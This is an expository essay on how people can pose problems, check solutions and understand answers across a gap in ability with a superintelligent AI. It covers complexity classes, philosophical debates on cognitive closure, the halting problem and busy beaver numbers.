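# Cognitive limits and superintelligence: posing problems, explaining solutions and checking claims across a gap in ability

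## What it means to pose, solve, explain and check a problem

Cognitive limits are the bounds on what a particular mind can work out or understand. People usually deal with their own limits by asking someone who knows more, which works well enough when the two are fairly close in ability but becomes less reliable as the gap grows. Much of the current interest in the subject comes from the prospect of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. People using such a system would regularly receive answers they could not have found themselves, and they would have to decide what to do with them.

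Suppose a dispatcher at a haulage firm gives a far more capable AI system a table of distances between 60 delivery addresses and asks for the shortest round trip that visits each address once. The system returns a route of 912 kilometres and claims that no shorter one exists. She can confirm the route's length in a few minutes by ticking off the addresses and adding up 60 distances, but she has no similar way to confirm that it is the shortest. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible round trips, too many to check, and software that avoids checking them all would only give her another computation to trust. She should probably use the route anyway, since a good route is useful even if it isn't the best one. If the system instead claimed that a new drug has no dangerous side effects, she would be unable to confirm the part that matters.

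### Four acts

That exchange shows how the four acts differ. The dispatcher posed a problem by stating it precisely enough to settle what would count as a solution. The system solved it, if its claim is true. Nobody has explained the answer yet. After an explanation, she would understand why the route runs as it does, or why every alternative is longer. She checks the answer when she adds up the distances and decides whether to accept it.

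Being good at posing, solving, explaining or checking problems does not make anyone good at the other three. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long struggle to fill in but only a few seconds to check. For factorisation, we can count the steps. 62,615,533 is the product of two primes, 7,907 and 7,919. Trying the primes in order, starting from 2, takes 999 divisions to reach the smaller factor, while confirming both factors takes a single multiplication. Posing the problem was just as easy, because it only required picking two primes and multiplying them.

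The person who does that multiplication becomes certain of the answer without learning how anyone found it, so people can check an answer that no one has explained to them. Conversely, a fluent account of why a bridge will stand can convince everyone who hears it and still be wrong. Explaining also differs from solving, since many good teachers explain theorems that they could never have discovered.

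These separations now matter in practice. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but left explaining its new ideas to future work.

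In AI research, scalable oversight means methods by which a weaker overseer judges or trains a more capable AI system. They are called scalable because researchers hope they will keep working as the system improves and the overseer doesn't. An overseer does not need to be good at all four acts. She can manage without solving the problem, as the dispatcher does, and sometimes without an explanation, but then she needs a method of checking that is within her own abilities.

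### Time, concepts and intuition

A person who cannot solve or check something may just lack enough time or memory. The dispatcher, for example, understands what it would mean to compare her 7 × 10⁷⁹ routes, but there are too many to compare. Tools relieve this kind of limit better than they relieve any other. Pen and paper extend memory, and computers extend both memory and speed. Institutions split work between people and continue it beyond any one lifetime.

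It is less clear how much institutions add. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one participant estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. Another replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The figures are weak evidence because they come from a forum comment without the underlying data. On either reading, though, it would be rash to assume that a thousand times as many researchers produce a thousand times as much insight.

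A missing concept is a different sort of obstacle, because more time does not remove it. A physicist in 1700 with unlimited paper could not have written down general relativity using the concepts of the day, because curved spacetime was not among them. Later physicists formed the concept, and universities now teach it to undergraduates. Institutions are very good at storing concepts and passing them on, but somebody has to form them first. The obstacle may also be permanent in some cases, because a mind may be unable to form some concepts at all, as a dog cannot form those of calculus. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this cognitive closure. A computer can produce correct results for people who lack the concept, but they would not know what the results were about.

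The mildest limit is a lack of intuitive grasp. Mathematicians work reliably in ten-dimensional space, though none of them can picture it. They have the concept, prove things with it and catch each other's mistakes, but they don't see intuitively why a result has to be true. Diagrams and long practice help a little. People easily confuse this limit with a missing concept. Physicists who complain that nobody understands quantum mechanics are usually talking about intuition, and they still calculate with the theory very successfully.

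### Superintelligence and its forms

Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance and leaves open how a system achieves it. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) does the same, defining it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. The 2014 book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which bear on human limits in quite different ways.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage from Bostrom's book in which he calculates that an emulated mind running a million times faster than a person would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. A factor that large is not absurd, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, although a clock cycle and a nerve impulse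 don't do the same amount of work.

A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 5*, it does best at tasks that can be split into parts and worked on in parallel, and it improves through more members or better organisation.

The forum entry *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as the typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent". Such an intelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between people and other animals, or between people with and without some particular cognitive capacity.

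Only quality superintelligence clearly raises the question of problems beyond human reach. A person with enough years could in principle follow anything a fast, human-type mind produces, since a human might have taken each step. A reader may well die before finishing a thousand years of such work, in which new concepts build on other new concepts, but the obstacle is still a lack of time. In a collective, some member can follow each part even if nobody understands the whole. A quality superintelligence, however, might rely on ideas that humans would not reach in any amount of time.

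Two considerations blur the line between speed and quality superintelligence. Bostrom himself argues that the three forms differ in what they can do directly but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. A speed superintelligence that spent its millennium designing a better kind of mind would leave people facing the quality form. Also, a person with unlimited paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so if a quality superintelligence is a program, a human could in principle compute everything it computes. The difference in what they can compute would then seem to be only one of speed, but the person might not understand the result. Someone who executes a trillion instructions one at a time may, like the dispatcher, copy out the right answer without knowing what it means.

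A superintelligence would have limits too. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos would severely limit some abilities of any system that obeys the laws of physics, however much computing power it had. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial measurement error ε grows as ε·e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth, and a forecast is useful until the error reaches some size a, then the forecast lasts for a time of (1/λ)·ln(a/ε). Because of the logarithm, even large gains in precision lengthen the forecast only slightly. If errors grow tenfold every three days, instruments ten times as precise extend the forecast by three days, and instruments a thousand times as precise extend it by nine. Heninger and Johnson note that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess from the historical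 climate of the place. Better measurement could extend that somewhat, but quantum effects make perfect precision impossible.

Their argument concerns prediction, and the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not. The argument sets no comparable limit on proving theorems or designing machines. Mathematics has stricter limits. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will ever finish running, and this holds however capable the machine running the algorithm is. Such limits let a less capable person reject some claims without checking the working, such as a system's claim that it can forecast the exact weather for a day two months ahead or has a method that settles Turing's question for all programs.

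### Measuring the distance between solving and checking

Computer scientists measure how much work a problem takes by how the number of steps in an algorithm grows with the size of the input, n. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement, and n might be the number of addresses on the dispatcher's list. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if each added item multiplies it by a fixed factor, as in 2ⁿ. For a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the two compare as follows.

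| n | n³ steps | Time needed | 2ⁿ steps | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | a millionth of a second | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | about a ten-thousandth of a second | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | a thousandth of a second | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

In the exponential column, a millionfold increase in speed lets a machine handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A speed superintelligence with nothing better than exhaustive search could therefore solve only slightly larger problems than everyone else.

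P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of extra information that lets someone check the answer in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" belongs to NP, because the 912-kilometre route is itself the certificate for "yes". The definition promises nothing for "no". The system's other claim, that no trip is shorter than 912 kilometres, is a "no" of exactly this kind, and nobody knows a general way to give such claims short certificates. (An ordinary Sudoku has a fixed size, so strictly speaking only the family of ever larger Sudoku grids belongs to a class.)

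Every problem in P is also in NP, since an algorithm that solves a problem quickly can also check an answer to it quickly. Whether the two classes are equal was still unknown when Basu and Sabin reported on the question on 28 November 2026. Most computer scientists expect that they differ, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Aaronson (2026), a prominent complexity theorist, puts his confidence that they differ at 96 per cent in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 per cent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger conjecture that a standard problem in NP needs fully exponential time. P and NP could still differ, because the hardest problems in NP may need time that grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

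Basu and Sabin point out that even a proof that P equals NP might change little in practice, because the algorithm could be too slow to use. A running time of n¹⁰⁰ counts as polynomial, but at n = 2 it already takes the 40 trillion years in the table. Particular problems can also turn out to be easier than people thought while the general question stays open. Nobody has proved that factorisation is hard, for example. The Hindustan Times reported in *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* that AI companies have privately told the United States government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. The government has not said which systems the findings affect, so it is unclear whether they involve factorisation.

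PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, because a machine can try every possible certificate in turn, erasing each one before writing the next. Computer scientists expect PSPACE to be larger than NP. A typical problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves, on a board of any size. A single winning game proves very little, since the opponent might have played differently. If the opponent has 30 possible replies at each of 20 turns, a complete winning strategy has to cover about 3.5 × 10²⁹ lines of play, which is too many for anyone to read.

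## Whether being able to ask a question means being able to grasp its answer

People can ask how a brain produces consciousness, but nobody has given an answer that convinces most of those who study it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people who understand a question like this would also understand the answer if someone told them. If they would, a superintelligence could in principle explain the answer to any question people can ask, given enough time and patience. Much of the disagreement is about what it takes to understand a question.

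### Why a mind might be closed

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides the things that puzzle people into problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. In *Idan Landau and Noam Chomsky on Skepticism* (2020), he says he first published the distinction in a 1976 essay. He expects mysteries for a biological reason, which he calls a truism in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014). The genes that allow a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects that whatever makes people good at learning some things likewise puts other things out of their reach. Rats never learn to run a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, however long they are trained, because they have no concept of a prime. What counts as a mystery therefore depends on the organism. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in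 ways that people can only sometimes match, and then only with instruments.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor used the term epistemic boundedness for a similar idea, that constraints within the mind limit the kinds of problems humans can solve, and hence the kinds of things they can know.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn defines a type of mind M as cognitively closed to a property P if and only if the procedures by which M forms concepts cannot extend to a grasp of P. M is closed to a theory T if and only if those procedures cannot extend to an understanding of T. Closure is relative to a type of mind and does not make P any less real. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, describe two cases that the definition excludes. Nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible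 universe, but any other kind of mind in the same place would have the same limit, so this limit is not cognitive. The definition also excludes cases where people simply never get round to finding an answer.

McGinn supports the possibility of human closure by comparing people with other animals. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp things, such as electrons, that a monkey cannot. Minds, like bodies, are products of biology with different strengths and weaknesses, so it would be surprising if human minds alone had no blind spots.

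That only makes human closure plausible in general. McGinn has a separate argument about consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness, and asks how anyone could form a concept of that property. People can observe their experiences through introspection, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. They can perceive the brain, but only as an object in space, and McGinn cannot conceive of a spatial property that would make the link intelligible. He thinks inference from perception doesn't help either, because it leads to concepts too similar to the ones it started from. For example, people arrive at the idea of a molecule by imagining very small objects of a familiar kind.

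He concludes that people will never have the concept they need, and that bigger brains would not help their descendants if those descendants still formed concepts in the same way. If he is right, a speed superintelligence that worked like a human mind would also fail to explain consciousness.

### Understanding every sentence

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) finds the monkey example unconvincing. He points out that a monkey understands questions about electrons no better than the answers, so electrons never baffle it, whereas people are baffled by consciousness and can say what baffles them. Dennett therefore asks McGinn for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely can't understand the answer.

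Dennett also has a positive argument, aimed in particular at Chomsky and Fodor, who have both praised the human ability to parse, and so presumably to understand, an unlimited number of grammatical sentences. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he applies this to the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. If each book has 500 pages of 2,000 characters, drawn from a set of 100, the library holds 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ books. Nearly all are gibberish, but one must be the best statement of the solution to the problem of free will in under 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences, and another must do the same for consciousness. Dennett cannot believe that a normal reader of English would find either book incomprehensible. His opponents could reply that no book of any length would be enough, but he thinks nothing in biology supports that view.

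The argument doesn't justify its step from sentences to books, because a reader can understand every sentence of a text without understanding the text. For example, a page might contain 40 short definitions, in which each new word names an arrangement of two of the things that the previous word named. The last word would then stand for an arrangement of about 1.1 trillion of the original objects. If the arrangements were all different, nobody would have a clear idea of what the last word meant, even though a child could understand each sentence on the page. Similarly, someone who followed the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis one step at a time might reach the end with no idea why the hypothesis is true.

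Those are mostly failures of memory and attention, and people can overcome many of them with practice. Mathematicians learn to treat a long chain of definitions as a single familiar idea. A good book can also give readers concepts they lacked. A physicist of 1700 could probably have learned the concept of curved spacetime from a modern textbook that taught the mathematics first. To that extent Dennett is right, and 500 pages can teach a reader far more than their existing concepts would suggest.

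The word "best" is a bigger problem for Dennett's argument. Some book must be the best statement of the solution in English, but it may still be a poor one. McGinn would deny that English can express the solution at all. If the solution requires a concept that nobody can build from the concepts English speakers have, even the best book will fail to convey what its key word means. McGinn believes that a man born blind cannot grasp the concept of a visual experience of red, and on that view no number of true sentences about red would give him that concept. Dennett fairly objects that McGinn assumes this without arguing for it, but the Library of Babel argument assumes the opposite.

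Dennett adds in a footnote that the library also contains the most persuasive apparent refutation of each true book, and that nobody could tell which was which without outside help. Even a reader who would understand the right book might therefore fail to recognise it.

### Whether a question contains its answers

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel made a stronger claim in 2003, arguing that people can formulate the solution to any problem they can formulate, because understanding a question necessarily goes with understanding its possible answers. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, quotes him as calling this a conceptual truth. If it is, the creature that Dennett asked for is impossible by definition, and we don't need to study monkeys to rule it out. Kriegel does accept that some solutions may evade people and that evolved minds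 may be subject to some kinds of ignorance in principle.

Kriegel's principle works well for many questions. Anyone who understands "Is it raining?" also understands "yes" and "no", and many linguists treat the meaning of a question as the set of its possible answers. Even where the principle holds, though, a mind can know what would count as an answer and be unable to find it. The haulage dispatcher would understand any candidate route if she saw it but cannot find the shortest one. This isn't closure in McGinn's sense, because she has all the concepts she needs.

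Questions that begin with "why" or "how" fit the principle less well, because they don't come with a range of candidate answers. For thousands of years before anyone had the concept of nuclear fusion, people wondered why the sun shines. They knew roughly what they wanted, an account of where the heat and light came from, but they would not have understood the correct one. Kriegel could reply that they were able to understand it in principle, since their descendants did.

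That reply would not apply to what McGinn calls a Humean mind, after David Hume's theory that every idea is a copy of an earlier perception. Such a mind could not form the concept of an atom, because it could never perceive one. It might still watch ice melt and wonder why, but it would remain puzzled however long it thought. This description does not seem contradictory. If such a mind is conceivable, Kriegel's principle is not a conceptual truth, whatever human minds are like.

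Dennett might insist that a Humean mind doesn't really understand its own question. But by that standard, people couldn't be sure they understand theirs. McGinn accepts this. In a later blog post, *Interrogative Closure*, he suggests that people ask about mind and brain in borrowed words, such as "depends" and "emerges", and that they may be unable to find the answer because they cannot frame the question properly. Fodor once wrote that nobody even knows what it would be like to have the slightest idea how matter could be conscious. Dennett quotes the remark as an absurdity, but it shows that not everyone shares his confidence that people understand the question.

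### Closure that has nothing to do with questions

Dennett and Kriegel argue, in effect, that a monkey is ignorant of electrons because it cannot ask about them, and that the monkey is no guide to the human case because people can ask. Demircioglu grants much of this. He calls this sort of closure linguistic, because a creature has to understand questions about a property before it can grasp the property. But he argues that animals also have non-linguistic closure, which does not depend on whether they understand any questions. Humans could have that kind too, despite being able to ask questions.

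Dennett grants that a chimpanzee may readily grasp things that a dog cannot. Neither animal has a language for asking questions, so the chimpanzee's advantage presumably comes from some other difference between their minds. A dog that learned to ask questions might still lack whatever lets the chimpanzee understand more, and humans might lack something similar.

Demircioglu even grants that people can understand a question about any property, because doing so requires so little knowledge. A person who asks what theoretical physicists mean by "space–time" understands the question while knowing almost nothing about space–time. Kriegel's principle looks much less plausible if asking is that easy. A superintelligence could announce and name a newly discovered property, and people could immediately ask about it without being any closer to understanding it.

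Demircioglu defends a modest conclusion. He compares McGinn's argument with one by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who reasoned that other planets might have life because they resemble the earth in having moons and receiving sunlight, for example. Such reasoning can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously, but it cannot establish it. (A follow-up, *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, also rejects Kriegel's direct argument against McGinn's view of consciousness.) Language may matter for non-linguistic closure as well. People cannot sense X-rays, but they discovered them by combining instruments with theories they could hardly have built without language. Animals without language are therefore a weaker guide to human limits than McGinn suggests.

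Dennett emphasizes such aids. He argues that human brains draw on the work of millions of other brains, and that without pencil and paper they would probably be incapable of long division. In a later paper, Boudry and co-authors argue that people can combine the tools that extend their minds in an open-ended number of ways. They therefore challenge anyone who calls something a mystery to demonstrate that no possible combination would bring people closer to a solution.

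Nobody could meet that standard, because nobody can survey every tool that people might build. Failing to meet it is therefore poor evidence that human minds are open to everything. It is also unclear how to apply the standard when one of the tools is a superintelligence. A person who does long division on paper understands the result, but a person working with a superintelligence might have access to a theory that only the machine understands.

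### Having a true theory that makes no sense

Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn relies on an ambiguity in the word "understanding". Understanding something in the representational sense means having an accurate and connected account of it. Understanding a theory in the psychological sense means finding that it makes intuitive sense, which people can do with a false theory as well as a true one. Representational closure therefore means that a mind cannot, even in principle, produce a true theory of something, and psychological closure means that it cannot, even in principle, grasp that theory intuitively. They distinguish four predicaments that a mind can be in.

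| Predicament | Is the true theory within reach? | What makes intuitive sense? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The true theory | People and the circulation of the blood |
| 2 | No | Not the true theory, even if someone supplied it | Dogs and electrons |
| 3 | No | A false theory | Philosophers with a confident theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| 4 | Yes | Not the true theory | Physicists and quantum superposition |

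McGinn describes the bewilderment people feel when they think about consciousness, and he concludes that the true theory is out of reach. Vlerick and Boudry object that whether a theory feels right is a poor guide to whether it is true. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy made sense to people for centuries and was false. Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a superposition of two locations, which almost nobody finds intuitive, but physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe such particles accurately. People could therefore be baffled by consciousness and still be in the fourth predicament, in which they have the true theory, or could get it, but it never feels right.

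Vlerick and Boudry's criticism that McGinn overlooks the fourth predicament is only partly fair, because he considers something very close to it. He imagines God handing people the missing concept "on a plate" and thinks they would no longer find the link between brain and mind mysterious. He seems too confident, since many physicists still find quantum mechanics mysterious even though they have the concepts it requires.

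In his argument about how people form concepts, he also does more than report bafflement, although he relies on intuition in places. The argument's main weakness is his concession that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from either perception or introspection. If people can already form some concepts in another way, it isn't clear why the concept they need to understand consciousness could not be one of them.

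If Chomsky's account of the history is right, physicists have lived with the fourth predicament before. Galileo and his contemporaries considered a theory intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, through parts in direct contact. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton himself called an absurdity. He spent years looking for a mechanism and never found one. His successors gradually stopped requiring one and settled for theories they could understand, even if they could not conceive how the world could be as those theories described. By the nineteenth century few people found gravity strange, though nobody had found a mechanism.

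That history is fairly encouraging, because people did excellent science with a theory they found absurd. Vlerick and Boudry also quote Robert McCauley's remark that the ideas of a moving earth, deadly microbes and mostly empty solid objects were once as counterintuitive as quantum mechanics is now. Strictly speaking, psychological closure is permanent, and people have no obvious way to know in advance whether a theory will always seem strange to them. A theory may also stop seeming strange only because people have stopped thinking about what puzzled them.

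A superintelligence might often leave people in the fourth predicament. Suppose it gave neuroscientists equations for consciousness that correctly predicted which brain states patients would describe as painful. The neuroscientists might still not see why those states hurt. On Vlerick and Boudry's account, they could have representational access to the facts without that understanding, roughly as physicists do with quantum mechanics, because this access depends on how the theory relates to the world and not on how it feels to anyone.

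Physicists, however, worked out quantum mechanics themselves and know which experiments forced them to accept its strange assumptions. Vlerick and Boudry hold that a scientist may accept a theory she cannot intuitively grasp, provided she knows it came from reliable and thorough inquiry and testing. The neuroscientists would know little about the superintelligence's inquiry and would have to rely on whatever tests they could run themselves.

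They might also be worse off than the fourth predicament implies. Representational understanding, as Vlerick and Boudry define it, requires a coherent network of ideas that bears on the relevant facts. Someone who enters measurements into the equations and reads off predictions has no such network if the terms in the equations mean nothing to her. She has a true theory only in the sense that she has a copy of it. If her ways of forming concepts could never give those terms a meaning, McGinn would rightly count her as cognitively closed. One way to test whether she understands the theory would be to ask her to apply it to a case the superintelligence had not covered, or to spot an error that someone had deliberately put into the equations. Competent physicists can do both with quantum mechanics.

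### What survives

Chomsky's general claim that human minds may be closed to some domain is hard to reject. Even Dennett accepts it, and doubts only that anyone has found evidence of such a domain. But the claim doesn't identify which questions are mysteries. Chomsky said only that nobody could rule out in advance that free will was one, and Fodor's definition of boundedness gives no examples either. In *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021), John Collins discusses Chomsky's suggestion that people show their capacity for science by converging on the same theories. A failure to converge might therefore be a sign of a mystery, but it would be weak evidence, because geologists disagreed about continental drift for decades and then largely agreed.

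McGinn's most useful claim is that a mind could understand a question well enough to be puzzled by it but never be able to understand the answer. Neither Dennett nor Kriegel has shown that this is impossible. McGinn's claim that people are in this position with consciousness is much less secure, although Vlerick and Boudry say that they have only refuted his argument for it and have not shown that people can understand the answer.

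Nobody has yet met Dennett's request for an example with an undisputed case of a person who is baffled by a question and could never be helped by the true answer. So if people fail to follow a superintelligence's answer at first, that does not show the answer is beyond them. Kriegel's principle is most likely to hold for questions that fix the form of an answer in advance, such as which route is shortest or whether a program ever finishes. Anyone who understands those questions knows what an answer would look like, and the difficulty is finding the right one.

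## Problems that are easy to state and hard or impossible to solve

A mind can state problems that it cannot solve. Mathematicians have proved this for every mind that works like a computer program, which would include most superintelligences people imagine. The standard example is the halting problem, Turing's question of whether a given program ever finishes running.

### A program that defeats any given solver

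The usual version of Turing's 1936 proof builds a program on which a given solver fails. Suppose someone claims to have a solver, H, which takes a program's code and an input and always outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". Anyone with H's code can refute the claim in four steps.

1. Write a new program, D, which takes the code of any program P as its input.
2. Have D run H to predict what P does when P receives its own code as input.
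3. Have D do the opposite of the prediction. It loops forever if H outputs "halts", and it stops if H outputs "runs forever".
4. Run D on its own code.

In the last step, H has to predict what D does when given its own code. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H can avoid a wrong answer only by never answering, and then it doesn't solve the problem either.

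D is only a few lines longer than H, and writing it takes no insight into how H works. A beginner could therefore pose a problem that a superintelligence cannot solve, provided the superintelligence is a program and the beginner has its code. Extra speed would not help, and neither would an ability to learn, because the learning procedure is part of the code that D runs.

Turing's proof rules out any method that is right about every program, but it doesn't produce an individual case that nobody can solve. A different solver might predict D correctly, and so might a person who has watched what H does. For any single program and input, a trivial method gives the right answer, either one that always outputs "halts" or one that always outputs "runs forever".

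It also does not show that human mathematical insight goes beyond any machine, although J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that it does. Their reason was that people can see the truth of certain statements that a given machine cannot prove. But a person can only be sure of those statements by being sure that the machine's reasoning is sound. To apply the argument to themselves, people would need a copy of their own code and a guarantee that it contained no errors. They have no such copy, and they often make mistakes. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, then for each human mind there is also some program it cannot judge correctly, but nobody knows how to write that program down.

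### Systems that are allowed to say "don't know"

An obvious way out for H is to abstain when a question is a trap. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), examine what abstaining costs. They consider AI systems that either answer a question or output "don't know", and they define three properties:

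- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof or on testing, and it may be wrong.
- A system is a human-level reasoner if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. The simplest version of their proof uses a program that runs a system A on the question of whether the program itself will ever stop. If A outputs "runs forever", the program stops. Otherwise, it runs forever.

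If A is accurate, it cannot output "runs forever", because the program would then stop, or "halts", because the program would then loop. So A has to abstain, and the program loops forever. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program never stops, which solves a problem that A cannot.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit, so the result does not depend on infinite running times, which never occur in practice. For any number of steps T, they construct a program and a short proof that, if A is accurate, the program does not stop within T steps. A itself must either run for almost T steps or abstain. Another version replaces halting with other properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever enters any of a list of harmful states. This version assumes that A always finishes and does not itself enter the harmful states.

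They also relax the demand for perfect accuracy. Suppose that whenever A estimates a program's probability of halting, the estimate is within 0.25 of the true probability. If A always finishes, it still always abstains on some program that halts at least 99 per cent of the time.

The theorem is correct, but narrower than the phrase "human-level reasoning" suggests. A system does not meet Panigrahy and Sharan's definition if it misses a single problem that a human can solve, even one designed around the system's own code. A could outperform every living mathematician and still not meet it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases and that such a system might solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that retraining A to handle the program it fails on doesn't remove the limitation, because the same construction produces a new program that the retrained system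 fails on.

The human's advantage comes from being separate from A, as every other system is. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could therefore give the same short proof. But the proof depends on A being accurate. If A wrongly output "runs forever", the program would stop, and everyone who had relied on A's accuracy would be wrong about the program too.

### Busy beavers

The program that defeats H is contrived, but simple machines that nobody designed to be unpredictable can be just as hard to predict. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and its states are roughly the rows in its table of rules. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting, counting only machines that do halt when started on a tape of zeros.

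S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol Turing machine takes before halting, when started on a blank tape. It is a definite whole number because there are only finitely many such machines, but no algorithm can compute it for every n. An algorithm that did so would also solve the halting problem for these machines, which is known to be unsolvable. It could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps, and a machine that hadn't halted by then never would.

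*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) proved that S(5), the largest number of steps a five-state Turing machine can run before halting, is 47,176,870. It was the first new Busy Beaver value in over 40 years. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, and the collaboration checked all of it with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning machine in 1989. Anyone with a computer could confirm in moments that it halted after 47,176,870 steps, but it took until 2024 to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting.

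Nobody knows S(6). The best lower bounds need a special notation, in which 10↑↑k stands for a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below, so that 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by people who search for these machines, the record in 2022 was a tower of more than 15 tens. Quanta Magazine (2025) pointed out that even this number has more digits than there are atoms in the cosmos. In June 2025 a contributor known only as mxdys found a machine that runs for more steps than a tower of 11 million tens, and nine days later found another that runs far longer. The second machine's running time is a tower of tens whose height is itself a tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a tower of about eight tens.

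Size isn't the main obstacle, since people can reason about such numbers without writing them out. To determine S(6), someone has to settle whether each remaining six-state machine halts. On 30 October 2026 the list had 608 machines left, if machines that behave in equivalent ways count once. One of them, Antihydra, in effect does the following. Start with 8, and keep multiplying by one and a half, rounding down whenever the result is not whole:

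8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, 681, 1021, 1531, 2296, …

The machine halts if the list ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Of the 15 numbers above, nine are even and six are odd. If odd and even numbers keep appearing about equally often, as they seem to, the odd ones will almost certainly never get far enough ahead, but nobody has proved that they won't. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved question about what happens when you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1.

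AI systems have made progress on the list without removing this kind of obstacle. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), credits AI solvers with much of September's jump in the number of six-state machines solved. In October the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) described a Gemini-based system built by Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge. The system found compact rules for the behaviour of 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis, and proved the rules correct in Lean. The rules describe exactly what the machines do, often covering many steps at once, but nobody can yet tell from them whether the machines ever halt.

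For larger machines, with seven to fourteen states, BusyBeaverWiki's *Champions* lists record holders that enthusiasts found with Gemini or Claude in October and November 2026. It marks each of these as relying on an analysis by Claude that no one has verified.

### Questions that the usual axioms cannot settle

At some point beyond five states, standard mathematics can no longer determine the busy beaver numbers. Mathematicians can derive almost everything they ordinarily prove from a list of axioms for set theory called ZFC. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if axioms like these are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, they cannot be used to prove their own consistency.

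A Turing machine can turn that theorem into a question about halting. The machine generates every possible proof from the axioms, one after another, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this in ZFC, because doing so would prove ZFC consistent. Nobody can use ZFC to prove the value of S(n) either, where n is the number of states in the machine. Anyone who did could then prove that the machine never halts, by calculating that it is still running after S(n) steps.

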